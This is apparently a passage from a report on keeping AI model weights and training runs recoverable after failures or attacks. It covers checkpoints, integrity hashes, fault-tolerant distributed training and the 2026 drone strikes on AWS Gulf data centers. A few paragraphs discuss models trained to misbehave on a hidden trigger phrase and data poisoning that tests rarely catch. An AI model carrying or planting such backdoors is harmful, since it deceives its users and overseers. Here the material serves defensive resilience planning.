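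Know-how is the hardest part to archive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is spread across code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's expertise, so it can't be isolated in one file. The paper is about theft, but the same property makes backup difficult. One practical test is to have engineers who did not build the system restore it using only the archive, and to record where they need a colleague's help, because those are the places where the archive is incomplete.

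### Checking that a surviving copy is sound

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. The owner signs the hash with a private key, so an intruder who alters the file cannot also replace the hash undetected. At two gigabytes per second, checking a 2 TB file takes about 17 minutes. Hashing the file in small pieces also lets the owner combine the good pieces of two damaged copies into a complete file, provided the damage is in different pieces.

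A hash cannot reveal corruption that preceded it. If faulty hardware damages a model on day 20 of training and the developer signs the finished weights on day 100, every later check will pass. The check is also worthless if an intruder has stolen the signing key. For the software around the weights, RAND recommends a read-only "gold image", a trusted reference copy that staff frequently compare with the software in use. This comparison also misses any flaw already in the reference copy.

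Older checkpoints let a developer return to a point before the damage. Keeping one for every five days of a 100-day run means 20 checkpoints, or 280 TB at 14 TB each. If the fault persists once it appears and a test can reliably detect it, the developer can find the last good checkpoint in at most five tests by repeatedly halving the range. Older checkpoints don't help if the fault was there from the first day. Keeping them also gives thieves more to steal, since a checkpoint from late in a run is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

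Good records make it easier to find a checkpoint saved before the model saw poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to record which version of their screening software checked each piece of outside data, so they can rescan it when detection improves. If a new scan finds poisoned examples, a training log can show when the model first saw them and which checkpoints came earlier. Guo and Tomlinson call for records that trace data through to its influence on the weights, though they consider this a significant engineering challenge.

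Behavioral tests check the whole system, including the tokenizer, code and chips, by comparing the restored model's answers with earlier results. They can miss small losses of quality. On a set of 1,319 problems like the one AMD used, the score of a model that normally solves 95 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a real decline of half a point could look like chance.

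Deliberate sabotage is much harder to find this way. An attacker may have trained the model to misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase. If one ordinary question in a billion contains that phrase, a test of 1,319 questions has about a 1 in 760,000 chance of including it. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available methods for detecting malicious training data insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An owner who suspects sabotage may therefore have to go back to a checkpoint from before the attacker had access, even if the newer model passes every test.

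### Openly released weights as a fallback

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Keeping more copies then doesn't conflict with secrecy, and there is no key to lose. Many owners in many countries hold copies of popular open models, so an attack on one country's data centers is very unlikely to destroy them all.

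The best closed models are still more capable than the best open ones, so falling back on an open model loses some capability. An open model may still be good enough to keep translation, programming help or office work going, but it gives a country no advantage over its attacker, who can download the same file. An open release also usually leaves out the optimizer's values, so it cannot replace a training checkpoint.

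The fallback model needs preparation too, because the sites that host downloads, or the networks leading to them, may be down after an attack. A government or company should keep its own copy, check it against the publisher's hash and test it on the servers it expects to have. If the model comes from a rival country, it may contain hidden triggers that ordinary tests are unlikely to find.

Organizations can also adapt an open model to their own work before an emergency. Some training methods store the adaptation in a separate file far smaller than the model. Only that file needs to be secret, and it is small enough to encrypt and copy to many places in seconds.

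## Experiments on continuing a training run after losses

Engineers have developed several ways to keep a training run going when some of its chips fail and tested them on real clusters and in simulations. Nearly all of this work is about equipment failures, so applying its results to an attack requires care.

### Why one failed chip stops the others

In a synchronous run, no chip can finish a step until it has the others' results. *FailBench* tested what happens when one result never comes by training small models on eight GPUs, dividing the work in eight different ways, and killing one worker program partway through each run. Six of the eight arrangements stopped completely. The surviving GPUs then sat idle for about ten minutes, the default time limit in PyTorch, the software used for the runs. Repeating one arrangement with a 30-second limit cut the wait to 30 seconds.

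The other two arrangements kept running. In one, a central server used the results of whichever workers answered within five seconds. That run lost 14 percent of its speed, about the share that one of its seven workers had contributed. In the other, each worker exchanged weights only with its neighbors. That run processed roughly 18 percent more examples per second after the crash, because two workers had fewer partners to wait for, but the model learned no faster. Operators who watch only speed can therefore overestimate how well a damaged run is doing.

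Failures are routine in large training runs. Han and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours.

Operators usually respond to a faulty machine by rolling the run back. They restart or replace the machine, load the latest checkpoint onto all the chips, and repeat the steps that came after it.

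### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating lost work. Suppose each save pauses the run for s seconds, the developer saves every T seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. Saving then takes up a share s/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives:

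best interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

*FailBench* credits the theory behind this rule to Young and Daly. The rule works well when the interval is much shorter than the time between failures.

If each save pauses training for 10 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves is just under eight minutes. Saving and repeated work then take about 2 percent of the time each. If failures come every 18 minutes, the best interval falls to two and a half minutes and the total lost time rises to 14 percent. Cutting the pause to one second would bring the total back to 4 percent, which is why so much research has gone into faster saves.

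A training job on about 100,000 GPUs could realistically fail every 18 minutes, a figure that *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes from the Meta-led paper on training at this scale. Each failure stops the whole job for about 10 minutes. If the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, it also has to repeat almost 17 minutes of work on average after each failure. By the formula in *PHOENIX*, the job would then spend only about 40 percent of its time making progress.

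The rule also gives a rough schedule for sending copies to another site. If a developer expects an attack on the training site once in ten years, and each off-site copy pauses the run for 10 seconds, the best interval between copies is 22 hours. If an attack seems likely once a year, the best interval is seven hours. On either schedule, the pauses and the work lost to attacks would together take up less than 0.1 percent of the run's time on average. A developer could come close to the 22-hour schedule with a daily courier, without any advanced technology.

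### Fast recovery from nearby memory

The fastest recovery methods avoid loading a checkpoint from storage. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) concentrates on failures that crash a training program but leave its chip usable, such as a contained memory error or a brief network fault. It cites two estimates of how common these failures are. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training programs could fix 73 percent.

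Leto keeps the weights and optimizer values in memory owned by a separate program on the same server, called the state manager, so they remain in place when the training program crashes. A "shadow trainer", on standby with its connections to the other chips already open, then takes over.

Some of the retained memory may be unreadable after a fault, so Leto keeps parity data in the server's ordinary memory and uses it to recompute the missing values. A crash can also interrupt an update partway, leaving some weights new and others old. To recover from this, Leto updates the weights in small chunks and resumes from the last chunk it completed.

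Kim and colleagues tested Leto on clusters of up to 72 GPUs, with a failure every 10 minutes. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems they compared it with. On one model, recovery time fell from 88 seconds to 16, and the share of time spent training productively rose from 80.5 to 94.2 percent. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, that share stayed at 95 percent or more when every failure left the hardware usable. When every failure disabled hardware, Leto did slightly worse than the system it was meant to improve on, because it then has to use ordinary checkpoints.

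Leto also makes frequent checkpoints less worthwhile because only hardware losses require them, so Kim and colleagues lengthened the best interval between checkpoints from 11 steps to 32. That is sensible for everyday failures, but a developer who scheduled off-site copies the same way would have older copies after an attack.

Xie and colleagues' PHOENIX can continue a training run after the loss of an entire server. During every step, it copies each server's optimizer values into the memory of another server. If a server fails, a spare replaces it and loads the optimizer values from that copy and the weights from other chips that hold the same part of the model. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, training resumed in under 40 seconds. The method needs a spare server in the cluster, and the server holding the copy has to survive.

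TierCheck, the system by Han and colleagues that keeps copies in neighboring servers of the same rack, also sends complete checkpoints to remote storage less often. It deletes the older copies in memory only after the remote one is complete. On 16 GPUs, it recovered from server failures 1.8 to 3.5 times faster than competing systems. It recovered from the loss of a rack, which requires the remote copy, 1.3 to 2.5 times faster.

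"Remote" here means outside the training servers, not necessarily in another city. Han and colleagues' examples include Lustre and Ceph, storage systems that operators often run in the same building as the chips, so a developer planning for an attack has to find out where the storage physically is.

| System | Location of the newest training state | Largest real test | What remains if the site is destroyed |
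|---|---|---|---|
| Leto | Memory of the same server | 72 GPUs | Any ordinary checkpoint stored elsewhere |
| PHOENIX | Memory of the same server and another in the cluster | 512 GPUs | Any ordinary checkpoint stored elsewhere |
| TierCheck | Memory of the same server and its neighbor | 16 GPUs | The last complete checkpoint, if the remote storage is off-site |

These systems are fast because the state stays close to the chips, so a strike on the site would destroy both. Distant copies are too slow to replace them for everyday use. Fetching the 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model over a 100-gigabit link takes about 19 minutes, so a job that fails every 18 minutes would make almost no progress. Developers need nearby copies to recover from ordinary failures, and off-site copies, made on a separate schedule, to recover from attacks.

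### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Another approach changes the training method so that one group of chips can fail while the others continue. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, came from researchers at Google DeepMind. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own part of the data. The learners combine their work only once every H steps. If θ_old is the shared value of the weights at the last merge and θ_m is what learner m has reached since, the average change over M learners is:

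Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Suppose a weight starts at 5.0 and two learners move it to 4.6 and 4.8. The decreases are 0.4 and 0.2, so their average, Δ, is 0.3, and subtracting all of it gives a new shared value of 4.7. In practice, a second optimizer applies the change and also carries forward some of the movement from earlier merges.

Merging less often greatly reduces the traffic between learners, but in the original method they all still had to wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. Their main experiments used eight learners and worked as follows:

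1. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress in the background to a central synchronizer, or "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors.
2. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments and merges one at every step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. This spreads the traffic evenly.
3. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. In most of the experiments, one was enough. If there is time to spare, it waits slightly longer so that slower learners can take part.
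4. The syncer collects the fragment from the available learners and merges their changes. A learner that has processed more data counts for more. If two learners process equal amounts per step but one has completed twice as many steps since the last merge, it gets twice the weight.
5. The syncer sends the merged fragment back. Each learner replaces its own version with it, having continued to train in the meantime.

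An absent learner gets a weight of zero in the regular merges. If it returns soon, those merges bring it up to date. After a long absence, it copies the model weights and optimizer values from another learner while the rest of the run continues.

The extra wait in step 3 improved quality in a test with two generations of Google's TPUs running at different speeds. With a quorum of one, the average score on text benchmarks was 51.4 without the wait and 55.3 with it. Requiring all eight learners gave a score of 54.4 but reduced goodput from 100 to 84 percent, because fast chips had to wait for slow ones.

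### Goodput, quality and bandwidth

Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters far larger than the ones they had. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. They compared systems including a conventional one that stops for every failure and an "elastic" one that can drop the affected group of chips, reorganize and continue.

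| System | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Two learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Each reorganization takes tens of seconds. It stops every chip in a conventional system but only an eighth of the chips in a system with eight learners. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips therefore reach the same goodput as one elastic system on 150,000 chips.

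Google's blog post on Douillard and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) compares the 88 percent with the non-elastic system's 27 percent. The elastic system's 58 percent is a fairer comparison, since *Decoupled DiLoCo* treats elasticity as an existing technique.

The simulated failures did little harm to the models. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (pieces of text or image data) while removing and restoring learners' capacity on the simulated schedule. It scored 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training without failures. After further training, the decoupled model scored higher than the conventional one in mathematics (28.7 against 23.8) but lower on a broad test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4).

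The largest models in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Douillard and colleagues found that decoupled training did relatively better as models grew, which is encouraging, but a trillion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than the largest one compared.

Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth than conventional training. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips calculating 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with the changes compressed to 4 bits per value. The 4-bit compression barely affected a test model, but 2-bit compression raised its error by 32 percent.

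If bandwidth needs grow in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would need about 34 gigabits per second with the compression, compared with about 8,000 for conventional training. A rich developer can build links that fast between chosen sites, but the sites that survive an attack may not have them. A method that works on ordinary connections would let the developer combine whichever sites are left.

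Douillard and colleagues also ran a real test across the United States, training a 12-billion-parameter model with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The bandwidth between regions was 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Douillard's post. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, while conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional run would have had better links. The test measured speed and did not include the permanent loss of a region.

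### From random failures to a destroyed site

Separate learners protect a run from the loss of a site only if learners at other sites hold everything needed to continue. Eight learners in neighboring buildings are well protected from each other's chip failures, but one attack could destroy them all.

When learners are at different sites, each one is also a live backup. It has a complete set of weights and its own optimizer values, at most a few dozen steps out of date. A developer who lost one site could continue from the others without loading a checkpoint, and would lose less training progress than by restoring from checkpoints delivered daily.

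In Google's simulations, chips fail at random and return after a delay, whereas a strike would permanently remove many chips at once. If it destroyed half the chips in a run, no software could raise goodput above 50 percent of the original allocation. In the ten-site example, losing two of the four training sites delays the run by 40 days if no other sites join. Restoring a 12-hour-old checkpoint and taking three days to restart would add about four days. Decoupled training could avoid most of those four days, but it would not shorten the 40-day delay.

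The simulated clusters also had far more chips, up to 2.4 million, while Douillard and colleagues describe their physical deployment as on the order of 1,000. They reproduced the effect of failures on learning by using less data per step. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model keeps improving, but it can't reveal problems that appear only when a million real machines have to reorganize.

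An experiment with three supercomputers comes closer to the loss of a whole site. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) extended DiLoCo to machines with different hardware and separate job queues. Sites left the run four times, and training continued. The software assigned the training data to sites in blocks and reclaimed any that a departing site had not finished. The model did not skip or repeat any block. A run that lost a site to an attack would need the same bookkeeping, because each learner trains on its own share of the data.

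The resulting model was clearly worse than one trained at a single site. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the single-site model. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from the departures and how much from distributing the training. It also used only one small model. There were four departures among three sites, so at least one site must have returned after leaving and then left again.

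Google's failure simulations remove chips from learners but leave the syncer running. The syncer's work is divided into as many parts as there are learners, and the design assumes that each part will keep running when its learner is gone. A strike on a site that housed both a learner and its part of the syncer would break that assumption.

If an attack destroyed the whole syncer, the learners would keep training at first, because they never wait for it. But they would no longer merge, so their weights would drift apart. New learners also couldn't join, because joining begins with a message from the syncer. As a fallback for extreme failures, Douillard and colleagues' system saves coordinated checkpoints of the syncer and the learners. To survive an attack on the syncer's site, those checkpoints would have to be stored elsewhere.

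Engineers might also rebuild the syncer by averaging the surviving learners' weights. They would lose the second optimizer's record of how the weights had been moving, which would probably disturb training temporarily, though nobody has tested this at scale. A standby syncer at another site would be safer. It would cost little compared with a learner, because it needs no AI chips and stores only the shared weights and the optimizer's record. Pathways, the Google software that assigns machines and coordinates the work, would need a standby too.

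The central server in *FailBench* has the same weakness. The run that continued after losing a worker depended on this server, which held the optimizer, and *FailBench* did not test a server crash.

### Adding replacement sites

Decoupled training could make replacement sites more useful. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues doubled the number of learners from four to eight for half of the run's work. Training time fell by 25 percent, the most that doubling the learners for half the work could save. A conventional system with the same extra machines saved no time, because of the time it spent reorganizing and exchanging data over slower links.

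This result supports the assumption in the ten-site example that a run keeps its speed per machine when new sites join. The mixed-TPU test also shows that the new machines can be a different generation from the old ones. But both generations came from Google, so the test does not cover a move between Nvidia GPUs and TPUs.

A new learner also needs the whole training state from an existing one. Sending the 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model would take more than six hours on a 5-gigabit-per-second link like those in Google's test. The other learners could keep training in the meantime, but the new one would fall too far behind to join smoothly, because Douillard and colleagues limit the transfer to 24 steps. Engineers would have to relax that limit or send the state some other way.

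### How far developers already train across sites

Several leading developers have trained a model in more than one data center, according to public statements collected in the research notes in *multicluster training*. Google trained its first Gemini models at multiple sites, with each group of 4,096 TPUs holding a complete copy of the model. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

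Sites that share a training run are often close together. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. An OpenAI paper quoted in *multicluster training* describes jobs that fill most of a data center or "even multiple datacenters in the same grid". A fire in one building would leave the others standing, but a grid-wide power failure could stop them all.

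Longer links are starting to appear. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart. OpenAI trains frontier models both in Abilene, Texas, and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, but it may be training different models in different places rather than spreading a single run across them.

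Power is the main reason for these links. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell all working on networks that join clusters in different regions. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would slow training by at most 5 percent.

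Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power, because it is simpler to run. Recent construction fits that view, since the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The same developers are both linking sites and building bigger ones, so an attack on the largest campus could destroy more compute each year.

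Spreading a training run across sites can make an interruption more likely. Google's first Gemini runs were synchronous across sites, and so is Epoch AI's 23-site design. If a synchronous run uses four sites, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a serious outage, the run has a 34 percent chance of being interrupted. The developer would lose fewer machines than if they had all been at one site, but would have to reorganize the run before the surviving sites could continue.

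How easily a training run could continue after losses depends on where its training state is stored. Each group of TPUs in the Gemini run held a complete copy of the model. But as Xie and colleagues explain, a common way to save memory is to keep several copies of the weights while dividing the optimizer values among the groups. If the groups are at different sites, destroying any one site removes part of the optimizer values. The developer would then have to roll back to a checkpoint, even though complete weights had survived. Keeping a full set of optimizer values at every site, or copying them between sites, would avoid this.

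### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across separate servers than pre-training. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and a learner adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is inference, which can run on servers that need only a fairly recent copy of the weights and don't have to exchange results with each other at every step.

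*ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system built this way. A small, stable group of data center GPUs does the learning, while machines scattered over long distances produce the rollouts. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the system matched the quality of strong centralized systems at a much lower cost. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a setup with 16 GPUs for learning in one data center and 8 for rollouts in another. With a 9-billion-parameter model, each training step took about 60 seconds, and better handling of the weight transfers cut the time rollout GPUs spent waiting by a factor of up to 19.

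Sending out new weights is the main difficulty. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run in which distributing a 62-gigabyte model took an average of 14 minutes per round, a rate of about 0.6 gigabits per second. One remedy is to send only the weights that have changed, since an update often leaves most of the stored values unchanged. *AuroraRL* (2026) combines this method with parallel transfers to train models on widely scattered GPUs without losing accuracy.

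Another remedy is to let rollout servers use weights that are a few updates old, but some training methods tolerate this better than others. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that many methods need examples from the current model, including forms of distillation, where one model learns from another's feedback on its work. Those methods would suffer more if an attack left only slow connections.

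An attack on the rollout servers would slow reinforcement learning roughly in proportion to the servers lost, while an attack on the learner would stop it. But the learner can be much smaller, and so easier to replace. In the ECHO-2 design, the developer could restart it from an off-site checkpoint on any suitable surviving cluster, then reconnect the scattered rollout servers. Those servers also hold recent weights, which could serve as an emergency copy of the model, though without the optimizer values.

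The same arrangement puts the weights in many more places where a thief could reach them, so the draft SL5 standard's limits on network links between sites would rule it out.

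## The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

The experiments on training runs deal with broken chips and crashed servers rather than attacks. The best evidence from a real attack on large data centers comes from March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Gulf sites of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history.

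The data centers were general cloud sites, where banks, delivery apps and software companies rented servers and storage. Customers could also train and run AI models there through the AWS services Bedrock and SageMaker. But there is no evidence that the strikes destroyed a frontier model's weights or interrupted a frontier training run.

Iran was retaliating for the US-Israeli campaign that had begun on February 28. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Guard then listed dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to Balents. An attacker trying to halt a national AI program would probably aim at a larger share of the country's computing power. These strikes are therefore better evidence about recovery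 than about how much would survive such an attack.

### What zones and regions protect against

AWS groups its data centers into regions, each covering one country or part of one. A region contains several availability zones, which AWS keeps separate so that a fire or power failure in one does not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones, and Bahrain has its own region.

| Where the customer's work is | Loss it can withstand | Loss it cannot withstand |
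|---|---|---|
| One zone | Failure of single parts or machines | Loss of that zone |
| Several zones of one region | Loss of one zone | Loss of most or all of the region |
| Two regions | Loss of one region | Loss of both regions |

A rented server and its disk are in a single zone. S3, the main AWS service for storing files, automatically spreads data across a region's zones, and AWS (2026) states that it can withstand the total loss of one zone. To protect against the loss of a whole region, customers mostly have to arrange their own copy in another region.

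### The first two days

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on Sunday, March 1, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators, leaving it without backup power. AWS moved traffic to the other two zones, and at first the region worked as designed. S3 ran normally, and customers who had spread their applications over several zones were unaffected.

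At around 10 a.m. the next day, about 17 hours after AWS first reported trouble, a second UAE zone began to fail. S3 returned many errors, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, including in the zone that was still working. At almost the same time, one zone in Bahrain lost power. Brookings dates all of this to a single day, which matches Seattle time, but in the Gulf it happened on March 1 and 2.

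AWS at first blamed the outages on a "localized power issue". According to The Stack, it named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after its first report. Drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and another had struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some cases the water used to fight fires caused more damage. Before AWS could restart the sites, it had to repair cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure staff would be safe.

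Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) says standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time. The 17-hour gap in the UAE suggests a slightly different explanation, that the second zone failed before AWS could repair the first.

A region that can withstand the loss of one zone is safe only if that zone is repaired before another fails. Suppose each zone has a serious failure once every ten years on average, independently of the others. If a repair takes one day, the chance that either of the other two zones fails in the meantime is about 0.05 percent. If it takes six months, the chance is almost 10 percent, not counting the risk of another attack.

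### How Bahrain lost its whole region

After the first Bahrain zone failed, the others kept working. AWS urged customers to use the time to copy their data to another region and linked to a script to set up the copying.

On March 23, Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its AWS region in Bahrain and that it was helping customers move elsewhere (Bensinger, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). An incident report collected by the outage tracker IsDown (2026) records trouble in a second Bahrain zone at about that time. MongoDB, a database company that runs much of its service on AWS, reported in its incident log that by April 1 workloads there had stopped operating and could not be moved or restored from backups in the region (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

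AWS says it lost the second zone in April. Whichever date is right, customers had at least three weeks between the first failure and the loss of the region.

Cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the first attack, and Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. AWS has not said which attack made the data there unrecoverable.

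### From hours of repair to permanent loss

AWS lengthened its recovery estimate in almost every assessment. On March 1 it expected power to return within hours. On March 2 it expected recovery to take at least a day, and later that day it warned of a prolonged recovery. On April 30 it told customers that both regions would need several months to recover, and it suspended billing there.

On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data held only in mec1-az2, the first UAE zone to be struck. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and on services that span the region. The loss in Bahrain was wider and covered all data held only in that region. AWS said the damage there had affected several zones and was more than its multi-zone services could withstand.

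In mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike, AWS still listed more than 100 services, including Bedrock and SageMaker, as disrupted in each region. It was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE but had given no completion date, and it planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Status page labels can be an unreliable measure of such recoveries. For example, MongoDB marked its incident as resolved on September 3 to tidy its page, while noting that the problem was continuing.

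### Which data survived

The test for weights, whether at least one usable copy remains, also applies to the data that AWS's customers stored in the Gulf.

| Where the only copies were in March | State after AWS's September notices |
|---|---|
| UAE, in mec1-az2 | Lost |
| UAE, in either of the other zones | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, in a service spread over the region | Recovery work continuing |
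| Bahrain, in any number of zones | Lost, unless the customer had copied it out in time |
| The Gulf and an undamaged region elsewhere | Recoverable from the distant copy |

AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

S3 in the UAE shows that a service can recover before all its data does. AWS changed the software so that S3 could run on the remaining equipment. By March 3, customers could save and read new files, but reading many older files depended on repairs to the damaged sites.

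One simple way to protect a file against the loss of any one of three zones is to cut it in half, calculate a third piece from the two halves, and put one piece in each zone. Restoring the file takes any two of the three pieces. AWS's notices don't describe how S3 arranges its data, but a scheme like this would explain why old files became unreadable while the third zone was still running. A developer who had stored a model's weights only in S3 in the UAE could have had pieces in all three zones and still been unable to load the model.

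AWS customers in Bahrain had three weeks to act, and AWS reports that most of them moved before the region became unavailable. Copying the 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model takes only 31 hours, even at 1 gigabit per second. But customers in the first UAE zone lost access to their data as soon as the power went off, so only copies made before the attack could help them.

Keeping a second copy in the neighboring country gave customers little protection. Amazon designed its UAE and Bahrain regions to fail independently, but the same enemy could reach both and had the same reason to attack them. A customer whose only two copies were in the UAE zone mec1-az2 and in Bahrain lost both.

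Backups stored elsewhere can also depend on services in the damaged region. AWS listed disruptions in both regions to its backup and disaster recovery tools and to its Key Management Service, which holds customers' encryption keys. AWS has not reported that anyone lost data because of a missing key.

### Work in progress

Customers in the damaged zones had to restart from the latest copy they could reach, and AWS advised them to launch replacement servers elsewhere from their most recent backups.

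EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, had its website running again in early March after moving it to AWS servers in another jurisdiction. It then had to restore missing data by hand from its own local systems, evidently because the cloud copy was incomplete.

Some services came back only in part. The software company Kong set up a temporary read-only version of Konnect on March 2, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers could connect their systems and download existing settings, but not change them.

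A copy of a database can survive an attack and still be unable to accept changes. MongoDB keeps several copies of a database, and a majority of them must agree on which one accepts changes. If a customer had one copy in each UAE zone and two zones were down, the third copy still held the data but could not form a majority, so it accepted no changes. The company advised customers to add voting copies in another region to restore a majority. It expected customers who already had copies in several regions to notice little or nothing.

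A synchronous training run spread over three sites would stop in the same way. Restarting it would take far more machines than restarting a website or database, so how quickly AWS's customers recovered is little evidence of how quickly a training run could.

### The missing capacity

AWS's Gulf regions fail the capacity test. If the three UAE zones were equal in size, the strikes took out two-thirds of that region's capacity, and the Bahrain region eventually lost all of its capacity. A target of restoring 80 percent within six months would have been due at the start of September. Two weeks after that, AWS announced permanent data losses and had no date for reopening either region.

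Amazon could absorb the loss. AWS's revenue reached a record annual rate of $169 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while both Gulf regions were disrupted, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion over the year, mostly on new infrastructure, according to Haranas. Amazon also kept the customers who moved to other AWS regions. The UAE and Bahrain had no other AWS region within their borders to fall back on, though other companies also provide computing there. A government that relies on a global provider should therefore ask how much capacity would remain in its own country after an attack, since the provider can recover without rebuilding there.

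The strikes may also affect what gets built next. In the ten-site example, a one-year halt in construction set the country back much further than losing half its sites did. OpenAI was expected to take 1 gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, about the size of Anthropic's campus in Indiana. It had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware. The war may not be the main cause of the delay, because nine months had already passed without a lease between the announcement in May 2025 and the first strikes. The UAE is still pursuing its AI plans and has considered building data centers underground.

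### Room in other regions

Customers could move only because AWS had working servers elsewhere. Inside the UAE, spare capacity ran short within hours. By 9 p.m. on March 1, with only one zone lost, AWS warned that new servers might take longer to start and that customers might have to accept a different type. After the second zone failed, AWS could not start any new servers in the region, and on March 3 it was still rationing them.

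Kong tried to move its services to working zones in Bahrain, the nearest alternative, but found that critical AWS services there were not responding. AWS recommended regions in the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific instead. When Bahrain became unstable again later in March, Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access* (2026) recommended that the security company's customers there move to Europe or India.

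These moves often worked. Careem, Talabat and several financial technology companies were running again in early March, according to EnterpriseAM, though the app and contact center of the Emirati bank ADCB were still down. In September, AWS reported that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, but it has not published how much computing capacity they needed or how long they waited for it.

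Most of this work could probably run on ordinary servers, which AWS has in many countries. AI chips are harder to find. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is, including for AI inference. The Gulf moves are therefore weak evidence that a developer could replace a lost training cluster as easily.

Some customers may also not have been allowed to move their data. AWS told customers to choose a new region that met their data residency requirements, the rules that keep certain data within a country or group of countries. A customer whose data had to stay in Bahrain could have used every zone there and still lost all the data.

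## Construction and wartime records on hardening and rebuilding

Customers who left the damaged Gulf regions moved to servers Amazon already had elsewhere. A country without such spare capacity has to protect its sites or rebuild them after an attack. Recent construction projects show how long that would take today, and German industry in the Second World War shows what can happen when an enemy attacks again during the repairs.

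### The cost of burying a campus

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, estimates that putting a frontier data center underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend that paper's argument that vulnerable data centers can help deter a race to superintelligence. They explain that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, but they give no figures for cost or time. Recent projects allow a rough check.

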